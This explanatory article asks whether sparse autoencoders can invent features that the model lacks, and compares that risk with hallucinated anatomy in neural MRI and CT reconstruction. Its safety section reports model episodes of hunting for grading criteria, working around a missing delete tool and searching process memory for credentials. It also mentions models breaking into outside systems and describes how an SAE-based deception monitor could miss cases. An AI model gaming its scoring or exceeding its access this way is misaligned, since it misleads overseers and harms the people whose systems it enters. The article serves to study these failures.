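# Can learned decompositions of model internals invent structure that is not there?

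## Sparse decompositions of activations and what a false feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no evident meaning, as the sum of a few components, many of which correspond to something people can name, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use the numbers inside a neural network to explain what it computes. The first well-known results, in 2023, came from small language models, and researchers have since scaled the method to large commercial ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

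Networks that learn from examples to reconstruct medical images sometimes add realistic details that the patient does not have. An SAE also learns from examples, so its decomposition might similarly include components that the model under study does not contain.

### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers for that token, called the activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each activation contains 2,304 numbers. Later layers work from these vectors, so the vectors must contain, in some form, anything the model has already computed about a token, such as that it belongs to a French sentence or closes a quotation. A feature is a property of this kind that the model itself represents or uses.

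Looking for features in single neurons, the individual units of a layer, mostly fails. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated things. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same layer can also contain neurons with one clear meaning. The network may have dedicated neurons for its most important or most frequent features and represent the rest with shared neurons.

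Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On their hypothesis a model stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A case with two dimensions and three features shows how this can work. Put the three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{f}_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{f}_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \mathbf{f}_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

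All three features change the first coordinate, so that coordinate alone looks like a polysemantic neuron. To read a feature, we project the activation onto its direction. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature appears at half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, and any two of these interfere much less.

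Superposition does occur in toy networks, where the experimenter knows the features in advance. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, and the tools below are based on it.

### The sparse autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as an equation. An activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries is a weighted sum of $m$ feature directions, where $m$ is much larger than $n$:

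$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \mathbf{f}_j .$$

The strengths $a_j$ are never negative and mostly zero. Researchers can observe $\mathbf{x}$. They know neither the strengths nor the directions, nor how many directions there are. An SAE estimates them in two steps. The encoder turns the activation into a list of latent values $\mathbf{z}$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

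$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors $\mathbf{b}$ are learned offsets. Each column $\mathbf{d}_j$ of the decoder matrix is the SAE's guess at one feature direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Dictionaries are large: Korznikov and colleagues gave theirs 32 latents for every dimension of the activation, which comes to 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss with two terms,

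$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\!\left[\ \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 \; + \; \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1 \right].$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latent values multiplied by $\lambda$, a weight the researcher sets, so every latent the SAE turns on increases the penalty. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) traces the idea to work on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field in 1996. Neither term measures what the model's later layers do with the activation.

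If training goes perfectly in the earlier example of a plane with three directions, the dictionary consists of $\mathbf{f}_1$, $\mathbf{f}_2$ and $\mathbf{f}_3$. Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions, with an offset of −0.2 for each latent, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The activation $\mathbf{x} = (1.9,\ 0.3)$ has projections of 1.9, −0.69 and −1.21 onto these directions. The offset lowers them to 1.7, −0.89 and −1.41, and ReLU leaves $\mathbf{z} = (1.7,\ 0,\ 0)$. The decoder returns $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (1.7,\ 0)$. The reconstruction error is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$, the penalty is $0.4 \times 1.7 = 0.68$, and the loss is 0.81. In the SAE's decomposition of this token's activation, only feature 1 is present.

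But the same activation also equals 2.07 times $\mathbf{f}_1$ plus 0.35 times $\mathbf{f}_2$, up to rounding. This decomposition uses two features and has no reconstruction error. Its loss is $0.4 \times 2.42 = 0.97$, which is worse than the 0.81 for one feature. With $\lambda$ lowered to 0.1, the two-feature decomposition has the lower loss, 0.24 against 0.30. The model may have represented a little of feature 2, or the 0.3 may have been noise. The two numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ are not enough to tell which, and the choice of $\lambda$ determines whether the decomposition includes feature 2.

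Newer designs control sparsity by other means. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents on each input and set the others to zero, BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent. Researchers usually describe the result by two figures. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and explained variance measures the quality of the copy:

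$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert_2^2} .$$

A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always outputting the average activation. These figures are interesting because of a premise that Korznikov and colleagues state in order to test it, that an SAE that reconstructs well from few latents will have directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ that line up with the true directions $\mathbf{f}_j$. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) observes that latents often match specific tokens, grammatical structures or patterns of meaning, which gives the premise some support, but neither term of the loss guarantees that the directions will line up.

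### Transcoders, crosscoders and auto-interpretability scores

An SAE describes the contents of one activation. A transcoder is a sparse network of the same shape, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. Because it does this through a few latents that people can inspect, researchers can substitute it for the layer and trace how one latent leads to another. *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's public collection for interpretability research, includes both kinds of tool for the company's Gemma 3 models.

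A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, either from several layers of a model or from two different models. Each latent has a single value on a given input but a separate decoder direction for each layer or model. When a crosscoder is trained on two models, a latent whose decoder direction has almost no length in one model looks like a concept that only the other model has.

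All these tools produce thousands of latents, too many for people to read, so an auto-interpretability score automates the check. A language model is given passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. Then a language model given only that description predicts which new passages the latent will fire on. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. It measures how well the description fits the firing pattern, but it does not test whether the original model uses the latent's direction.

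### Decomposition as an inverse problem

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an unknown object from incomplete or noisy measurements. In an MRI scan, the object is a slice of the patient's body, and the measurements are radio signals that each mix contributions from the whole slice. Physics determines which signals a given slice would produce, and this known process, from object to measurements, is called the forward operator.

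Reconstructing the slice from the recorded signals is harder, especially when the operator has shortened the scan by recording only a fraction of them. Many different slices would then have produced the same recording, and the differences between them make up the null space. Choosing among these slices requires a prior, which is whatever the method assumes or has learned about what bodies usually look like. A network trained on thousands of earlier scans has a detailed prior. Where the recording doesn't determine the image, the network can fill the gap with anatomy that is typical but wrong for this patient, which in imaging is called a hallucination.

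The SAE's task is similar in form. The activation corresponds to the measurement, the strengths $a_j$ to the object, and the directions $\mathbf{f}_j$ to the forward operator. The sparsity penalty is a prior, and in the small example above it favored one of two explanations that fit the data equally well. But the MRI engineer knows the forward operator, whereas the SAE has to learn its directions from the same activations it is used to explain.

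### Five kinds of false structure

The complaint that an SAE has invented a feature can refer to any of five faults. These faults have different causes, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

A *dataset direction* is a latent that reflects the SAE's training text rather than the model. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features ...?*, a LessWrong post, offers a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on a large corpus that leaves out Wikipedia, and someone else trains an SAE on the model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may well produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because the pattern recurs and giving it its own direction helps compress the data, even though the model never saw that syntax in training and has no direction reserved for it. The post distinguishes this from a harmless omission, in which the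 SAE misses a feature that the model has because the concept is absent from the SAE's data. Training the SAE on the model's own training text would not be enough to prevent dataset directions, since a concept can be common in a corpus without the model using it.

Some researchers would not call this an error. Activations on Wikipedia pages presumably do differ from those on other pages, and the latent captures that difference correctly. If SAE latents are only a convenient vocabulary for describing and manipulating activations, they don't need to do more than this. The post grants this view but replies that people often make a stronger claim, that the model itself represents the world through these features. A dataset direction makes the stronger claim false. Much of the disagreement over SAEs is about which of the two claims their users need.

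With a *merged or split feature*, the model represents something, but the SAE puts the boundaries in the wrong place. If a model has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", and the two often occur together, the SAE may learn a single latent for "red triangle" instead of one for each. It may also split one feature for numerals into separate latents for dates, prices and page numbers. These errors can be hard to notice because a latent with a narrow, specific meaning tends to look like a success.

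A *misfiring latent* has a correct direction but fires where the feature is absent or stays off where it is present. This can happen because the encoder and the decoder have separate weights, so $\mathbf{d}_j$ may be right while the rule that computes $z_j$ is faulty. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may stay off on "snake" because a more specific latent for snakes also encodes the first letter. Researchers call this fault feature absorption.

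A *phantom computation* is a step that a decomposition shows but the model does not perform. It is mainly a risk with transcoders, which learn to match a layer's outputs but may compute them differently. For example, a transcoder could match the outputs of a layer that answers small sums from a memorised table, while its latents appear to add the units and carry the ten. An SAE describes a single activation, so it cannot show a phantom computation by itself, but a person can wrongly infer one by combining SAE latents from several layers into an explanation.

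Lastly, a sound latent can have a *wrong label*. The latent corresponds to a real feature and fires where it should, but its description is false. For example, a latent that responds to French might be labeled "cooking" because the examples happened to be recipes. Descriptions are unavoidable because the outputs of SAEs "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it. A better description fixes the error without retraining, but most readers of a result see only the label.

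Only the dataset direction is a fully spurious feature, a latent that looks meaningful but matches nothing the model represents or computes. The merged feature and the misfiring latent are partly right, so they are more useful but also harder to detect.

### What depends on the answer

A researcher who treats latents as leads to follow up loses an afternoon to an invented one. The error matters more when a laboratory presents latents as evidence about a model's safety, as Anthropic has done in its system cards, which report its tests of new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE features among several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger effort.

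For that assessment, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline then selected latents for concepts that staff had specified beforehand, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by means the task's designers did not intend). Anthropic sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those on which any of these latents had a highest value at or above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude model clustered the flagged transcripts. Anthropic discarded clusters in which a latent had fired for innocuous reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceiver in it, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

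One transcript was flagged because a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model was searching the file system for files about how its task would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria. The commands in the transcript show the search without an SAE. The latent's label adds a claim about the model's internal state during the search, and most of the faults above could make that claim wrong. The latent could be a dataset direction that marks a common theme in the SAE's training text, or a sound latent for "looking for something hidden" with a label that is too sinister.

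In another episode, the conclusion depended more on how a latent was interpreted. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered doing so. Anthropic reasoned that training on such an episode might teach the model to override a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". Without the latent, the episode would look like a workable solution to a broken task.

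Anthropic also tested whether changing a latent's activity changes the model's behaviour. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched for them in the memory of a running process. When researchers added the direction of an "unsafe and risky code" latent to the model's activations, which is called steering, the model tended to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. When they subtracted the direction, the model pursued the task by ordinary means and did not consider the memory search. The direction therefore affects behaviour, which is better evidence than correlation. But few people would guess from the label that adding the direction makes the model behave less unsafely. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent encodes both the risky action and a negative connotation, and that at high strength the connotation has the larger effect on behaviour.

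False alarms in a system like this take up reviewers' time, but misses are more dangerous because a transcript that no latent flags may get no review at all. The LessWrong post describes how a false feature could cause misses. Suppose an SAE trained on a model's play in Civilization and Risk yields a latent for "strategic deception". Suppose also that the model actually uses a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in those games happened to cluster in one direction. A monitor built on the latent would work on the games but miss deception that arises from the broader feature elsewhere.

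Results with SAEs have been mixed. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that their team at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on a variety of practical tasks, got mainly negative results and moved most of its effort to other topics. The white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a different tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation directly into a written explanation. That tool can also invent things. In its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic warns that natural language autoencoders "can confabulate", and it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions more than its interpretability results.

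## False details in medical images reconstructed by neural networks

When researchers suspect an interpretability tool of inventing structure, they have no list of the model's true features to check its output against. The problem is easier to study in medical imaging, where researchers can scan a patient completely, delete part of the data, let a network reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare the result with the image from the full scan. In these comparisons, researchers have found false details that look like ordinary anatomy.

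### Why scanners record less than they need

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, the slow and rapid variations in brightness that add up to an image, one line at a time. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, explain that hardware limits how quickly the magnetic fields can change, and therefore how quickly the scanner can collect lines. The main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer of them. At fourfold acceleration (4X) the scanner records a quarter of the lines, and at 8X an eighth. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, lists benefits of shorter scans, including more comfort for patients who can't tolerate a full-length scan, less blurring from movement, shorter waiting lists and lower costs.

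Computed tomography (CT) builds images from X-rays, so measuring less is meant to reduce the patient's exposure to radiation. A lower dose makes the measurements noisier, and taking fewer views around the body leaves gaps in the data.

Sampling theory sets a minimum number of lines for recovering an MRI image from the lines alone. A method that uses fewer lines needs additional information. Parallel imaging gets it from several receiver coils that pick up the signal at different positions. Compressed sensing assumes that the image can be described with few non-zero terms, which is the same kind of assumption as the one behind an SAE's sparsity penalty. A neural network gets the additional information from past scans. Its developers delete most of the lines from complete scans and train the network until its output from the remaining lines resembles the complete image. The information the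 network learns this way is called its prior.

Most of the strong entries in the fastMRI challenge alternated between cleaning up the image with a network and correcting the result toward the lines the scanner had recorded. The correction keeps the image consistent with the recorded data, but it cannot check what the network fills in for lines the scanner never recorded. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes the field as balancing acquired data against a prior, and acknowledges that hallucinations "may not be entirely avoidable".

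### What the networks added and removed

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration used a network to sharpen a low-resolution abdominal CT image by a factor of four. The result showed two loops of bowel where the normal-resolution image showed one continuous loop, and elsewhere a plaque-like structure that the patient did not have. The researchers also count the removal of real structures as hallucination. This mostly fits the narrower definition of a hallucination as an added detail, because a network that erases a lesion usually replaces it with false, normal-looking tissue.

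The 2020 fastMRI challenge provides a broader set of cases because radiologists examined the work of competing teams. Muckley and colleagues used 7,299 clinical brain scans and withheld the complete data for 894 of them. Eight groups made 19 submissions across three tracks. Two tracks used scans from Siemens machines, at 4X and 8X. The third, called Transfer, used 4X scans from GE and Philips machines, although teams could train only on Siemens scans.

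The organisers chose three finalists in each track by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares an image with a reference and equals 1 for a perfect match. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then ranked the finalists' reconstructions of 18 cases, six per track, by how well each image showed the pathology. The cases included tumors, strokes and the after-effects of surgery. The radiologists had the image from the complete scan as a reference and did not know which team had produced which reconstruction.

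At 4X, two teams' networks added false blood vessels next to a spot where something had distorted the magnetic field. Muckley and colleagues suspect that surgical staples caused the distortion near one of these vessels. At 8X, a network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and it blurred the edges of a mass in the same image. In the Transfer track, a network added a false feature, and the organisers couldn't say whether it looked more like a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a prominent vessel.

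Some networks made the opposite error and turned an abnormality into a normal structure such as a sulcus or a vessel. This is arguably worse for the patient, because a radiologist may order another scan after seeing a suspicious false detail but would have no reason to follow up on a normal-looking structure. In at least one image, both errors seem to have happened in sequence. Muckley and colleagues think an early part of the network created an artifact and later parts made it resemble healthy anatomy.

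The radiologists were much happier with some tracks than with others. For some 4X images, they had trouble seeing any real difference in how the finalists depicted the pathology. At 8X and in the Transfer track, several said none of the images would be acceptable. One Transfer finalist averaged 3.08 for artifacts on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (unacceptable), where 3 means the artifacts would impair diagnosis.

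The challenge provides examples of hallucinations but did not measure how often they occur. It also simulated fast scans by deleting lines of data from slow ones. The signal can decay differently during a real fast scan, and Muckley and colleagues advise testing the methods on real fast scans before any clinical use.

### New artifacts in clinical scans

Hospitals already use Deep Resolve Boost, a network-based reconstruction product sold by Siemens Healthineers. *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI* explains that noise had long limited how far hospitals could accelerate a scan, and the product mainly removes this noise. Hakim and colleagues (2026) compared accelerated brain scans reconstructed with the product to standard ones. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) quote the results in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not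 rare.

Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases. The other percentages refer to sequences, the separate series of images that make up one MRI examination, each with its own settings. In 95.7% of sequences, the accelerated version had the same quality as the standard one or better. Artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3% of accelerated sequences, and 84.8% contained new ones. The accelerated images also showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly. Most accelerated sequences therefore evidently contained new artifacts even though their overall quality was rated at least as high as that of the standard version.

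The 84.8% figure supports a weaker claim than the one Iagaru and colleagues use it for. It does not show that 84.8% of patients received an image with invented anatomy, because one patient has several sequences and a new artifact may not have been invented by the network. Siemens Healthineers warns users that removing noise can make known artifacts stand out, and that faster scanning moves some of them, such as the infolding artifact, in which tissue from outside the field of view appears inside it. An artifact that has moved looks new in a side-by-side comparison, even though ordinary physics caused it.

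The images of two patients are better evidence of a risk of misdiagnosis. For both patients, the accelerated image had less noise and slightly better overall quality than the standard one, but it also had new signals in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Hakim and colleagues checked the other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, and found no lesions there.

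### Why the errors are convincing

Radiologists are used to artifacts from metal implants or gaps in the measurements, which look wrong even to someone who has never seen the correct image. Kc and colleagues show examples of both beside the false bowel loop, which looks like real bowel. Because the network fills gaps with typical anatomy, its mistakes take the form of vessels, grooves and tissue boundaries. They may also appear in an unusually clean image, as in the temporal-lobe cases, where the lack of noise could make a reader more confident.

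Overall quality scores do little to reveal hallucinations. The challenge images with hallucinations had high SSIM scores, so an image can score well even when it shows a false vessel. SSIM was still useful for comparing networks. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest score also received the radiologists' best rank.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with another common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB):

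$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{peak}^2}{\text{MSE}} .$$

Here "peak" is the largest possible brightness, and MSE is the mean squared error over all voxels, the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image. Suppose an image has one million voxels, each 1 mm across, and a typical squared error of 1, so that the squared errors sum to 1,000,000. If the network erases a lesion of 100 voxels and the error at each is eight times the typical size, each voxel's squared error rises from 1 to 64, which adds 6,300 to the sum. The MSE rises by 0.63%, and PSNR falls by about 0.03 dB.

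Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, arrive at the same figure, under their own assumptions about the errors, for a lacunar infarct of 100 mm³. This is a small stroke deep in the brain, about the size of a pea. A doctor would want to know about it, but anyone comparing two networks would consider a difference of 0.03 dB negligible. Explained variance, the usual score for an SAE, is also based on average squared error, so a fault confined to a few inputs could leave it almost unchanged.

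Radiologists can catch errors that don't show in the averages, but developers seldom ask them to assess the images. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both a score of this kind and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. They linked 39% of the studies of generative networks to hallucination, the highest share among the four largest families of methods, yet only 11.3% of the generative studies had an assessment by readers. They linked 47% of the studies of self-supervised networks, a smaller family, to hallucination, and none of these had an assessment by readers. The true shares may be higher, because they categorized the studies from titles, abstracts and index terms.

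The challenge judges could look at the image from the complete scan, but even an attentive radiologist in a hospital can't, because the purpose of acceleration is to avoid making that scan. Siemens Healthineers offers a partial substitute, an optional preview series that reconstructs the same data by a conventional method, and suggests using it to judge whether the scan settings are reasonable. If a vessel appears only in the network's version, a radiologist has grounds for suspicion. But the preview comes from the same incomplete recording, so it can't confirm a detail that the recording doesn't determine. Other sequences are a better check because they are new measurements of the same tissue, and they settled the temporal-lobe cases. However, a radiologist has to suspect the detail before looking for it in other sequences, and those may be accelerated as well.

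### Reader studies that support accelerated scans

Despite these cases, studies in which radiologists compare accelerated and conventional images mostly favor acceleration. Muckley and colleagues note that by the time of the 2020 challenge, a study had found 4X network reconstructions of the knee clinically interchangeable with conventional images. That study used a network similar to the baseline that the challenge's winning team later improved on.

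Later studies cover commercial products and more parts of the body. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* bases the conclusion in its title on scans of 26 patients with and without Deep Resolve. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences of the brain, spine, neck and other regions without knowing which method had produced which image. In *Accelerating brain T2-weighted imaging using artificial intelligence–assisted compressed sensing*, a study of 98 patients, one brain sequence took 35 seconds instead of 159. Two observers gave the fast images a median quality rating of 4 without the final network reconstruction and 5 with it. The slow scan also received a median of 5.

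Both of these studies assessed image quality, which was also high in the scans with false temporal-lobe signals. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* assessed something closer to diagnosis, which was readers' confidence in detecting lesions. Two neuroradiologists rated their confidence on eye-socket scans from 25 patients, with acceleration of up to 75%. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the network's images and the conventional ones. The network's images had sharper edges, but the more experienced reader preferred the conventional ones for detail inside tissues.

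These results are good evidence that accelerated scans are usable and that the networks do not routinely spoil them. They are weaker evidence about false details, because a convincing false lesion would leave a reader just as confident as a real one. The studies are also small. If a study of 98 patients had looked specifically for false details and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 25 patients, it could be as high as 11%. A hospital that scans thousands of people a year would want a much lower limit. The review by Mai and colleagues also does not estimate how often reconstructions in clinical use erase a lesion, since it examines how researchers evaluate reconstructions.

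## Why a reconstruction can fit the measurements and still be wrong

Most of the strong fastMRI entries corrected their images to fit the recorded data more closely. This correction cannot rule out false details, because different images can produce exactly the same data.

The smallest example is a sensor that measures only the sum of two pixels' brightness. If the sensor reads 4, the pixels may be (3, 1), (2, 2) or any other pair that adds up to 4. A deterministic reconstruction method receives the same number in every case, so it gives the same answer. If that answer is right for (3, 1), it is wrong for (2, 2). A method that picks at random can sometimes be right about each pair, but no method can be reliably right about both. More training doesn't help, because the reading is the same for both pairs.

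### The null space

The general form of the problem is

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{e} .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the $N$ pixel values of the unknown image, $\mathbf{y}$ lists the $m$ measurements, and $\mathbf{e}$ is noise. The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ is the forward operator. For the two-pixel sensor it is the single row (1 1). For an MRI scan, it computes the spatial frequencies of the image and keeps only the ones that the scanner records. The null space of $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of changes that have no effect on the measurements:

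$$\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{A}) = \{\mathbf{d} : \mathbf{A}\mathbf{d} = 0\} .$$

Because $\mathbf{A}$ is linear, $\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}) = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{A}\mathbf{d}$, which equals $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}$ when $\mathbf{d}$ is in the null space. In the two-pixel example, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), which brighten one pixel and darken the other by the same amount. Every image is the sum of a part the measurements determine and a part in the null space. The image (3, 1), for instance, is (2, 2) plus (1, −1). The reading of 4 determines the (2, 2), and the method's prior has to supply the null-space part.

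Null spaces in imaging are very large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; final version in *SIAM Review*, 2025) illustrates this with a typical MRI scan ("kernel" is another name for the null space). An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values. A scan that records a quarter of the spatial frequencies supplies 16,384 measurements, which leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions. The paper also shows when the null space makes false details unavoidable.

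A problem with no null space can be almost as ambiguous. Suppose a second sensor measures the first pixel plus 0.99 times the second. The two sensors read 4 and 3.98 for the image (2, 2), and 4 and 3.99 for the image (3, 1). Perfect readings would distinguish the images, but noise of 0.01 could make one look like the other. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Removing blur from a photograph is a common example.

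### How a detail passes from one image to another

Let $\Psi$ be any reconstruction method, and let $\mathbf{d}$ be a detail in the null space, such as a small lesion that the measurements miss completely. Suppose the method correctly reconstructs the image $\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}$, which contains the detail. Then for the image $\mathbf{x}$, which does not,

$$\Psi(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}) = \Psi(\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d})) = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d} .$$

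The first equality holds because both images produce the same measurements, and the second because the method reconstructs $\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}$ correctly. The method therefore adds the detail to an image that lacks it, which Gottschling and colleagues call detail transfer. By the same argument, a method that reconstructs the clean image correctly must erase the detail from the other one. Both results hold regardless of how the method works or how its developers trained it.

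Real measurements contain noise, real methods are only approximately right, and a real detail may be nearly invisible rather than completely so. The first theorem in the paper allows for all three. It requires a limit on the method's Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the measurements that caused it. A small $L$ means that the method is stable. Suppose that

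$$\lVert \mathbf{A}\mathbf{d} \rVert \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert \Psi(\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d})) - (\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}) \rVert \le \delta .$$

Then for any noise $\mathbf{e}$ of size at most $\delta$,

$$\Psi(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{e}) = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{z}, \qquad \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert \le (1 + 2L)\,\delta .$$

In the proof, the measurements of the two images differ by at most $2\delta$, counting the noise, so the outputs differ by at most $2L\delta$. The method's error on $\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}$ adds another $\delta$.

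In the example with two sensors, $\mathbf{x}$ is (2, 2), $\mathbf{d}$ is (1, −1) and $\delta$ is 0.01. If $L$ is 1, then $\mathbf{z}$ has length at most 0.03, while the detail $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1.41. A method that reconstructs (3, 1) correctly therefore also outputs almost exactly (3, 1) when the pixels are (2, 2). If $L$ is 100, the limit on the length of $\mathbf{z}$ rises to 2.01, which is more than the length of the detail, so the theorem no longer guarantees a false detail.

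Stability therefore does not prevent this kind of error. For the single sensor, a rule could split the reading equally and then move one unit of brightness from the second pixel to the first, so that a reading of 4 becomes (3, 1). A small error in the reading causes an even smaller change in the output, and the output always fits the reading exactly. But the rule adds the same false contrast to every uniform image. Iagaru and colleagues have since proved that a method can be so stable that it must hallucinate some small details.

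The second half of the theorem is that neural networks meeting its conditions always exist. But the network in the proof ignores its input and always outputs $\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{d}$, so the proof shows nothing about the networks that ordinary training produces.

### A cartoon in a brain scan

To test whether trained networks transfer details, Gottschling and colleagues inserted two details, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse, into a brain image. They designed the Mickey Mouse to lie exactly in the null space of a scan that records 20% of the spatial frequencies. The thumb has a large effect on the measurements. They trained a network to reconstruct this image along with 1,200 other brain images from the fastMRI collection. The training set did not include the same brain with only the thumb, or with neither detail.

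The network reconstructed the training image accurately, including both details. When the researchers gave it the measurements of the brain with only the thumb, it added the Mickey Mouse. It also added the Mickey Mouse, but not the thumb, to the clean brain.

The network had to give the same answer for the brain with only the thumb as for the training image, because the Mickey Mouse contributes nothing to the measurements and the two sets were identical. For the clean brain, the proof shows only that the network had to be wrong about at least one of two images with identical measurements, the clean brain and the same brain with only the Mickey Mouse. It was wrong about the clean one. The thumb did not transfer because its absence changes the measurements, and the network's output changed with them.

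The researchers ran a similar test on simulated CT scans taken from 50 angles, with the word "SIAM" as the detail. This time the detail was close to the null space but not in it, so it had a small effect on the measurements. They trained a network on 25,000 images of ellipses and then on 95 CT images, one of which contained the word. When the network reconstructed the version of that image without the word, it added the word anyway. A network can therefore add a false detail even when that detail would slightly change the measurements.

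These experiments demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in hospitals. The researchers designed the details to be invisible or nearly invisible, and tested each network on an image it had already seen with the detail added. A real lesion usually affects some of the recorded frequencies, so the data contain some evidence of it, and a new patient's brain is not in the training set.

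### Good results on every known image

Developers judge a network on many images, and might hope that small errors on all of them rule out hallucination. The first of two results that Gottschling and colleagues describe as "no free lunch" theorems shows that this does not follow. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a finite set of images on which a method with Lipschitz constant $L$ has an error of at most $\delta$, and let $\mathbf{d}$ be a detail with $\lVert \mathbf{A}\mathbf{d} \rVert \le \delta/(4L)$. Then there are infinitely many larger classes of images that include $\mathcal{T}$ and on which the method hallucinates. If a random image $\mathbf{X}$ from such a class belongs to $\mathcal{T}$ with probability at most $q$, then with probability at least $1 - q$

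$$\lVert \Psi(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{X}) - (\mathbf{X} + \lambda\mathbf{d}) \rVert \le 2\delta$$

for some number $\lambda$ of size 1, which may be negative or complex. If images from $\mathcal{T}$ make up 1% of those the method encounters, it gets the detail wrong in at least 99% of cases.

The proof constructs such a class by taking one image from $\mathcal{T}$ and adding many variants of it, each containing a version of the detail plus a tiny adjustment. All the variants have nearly the same measurements as the original, so the method returns something close to the original for each of them. In this construction, the method therefore erases details rather than adding them.

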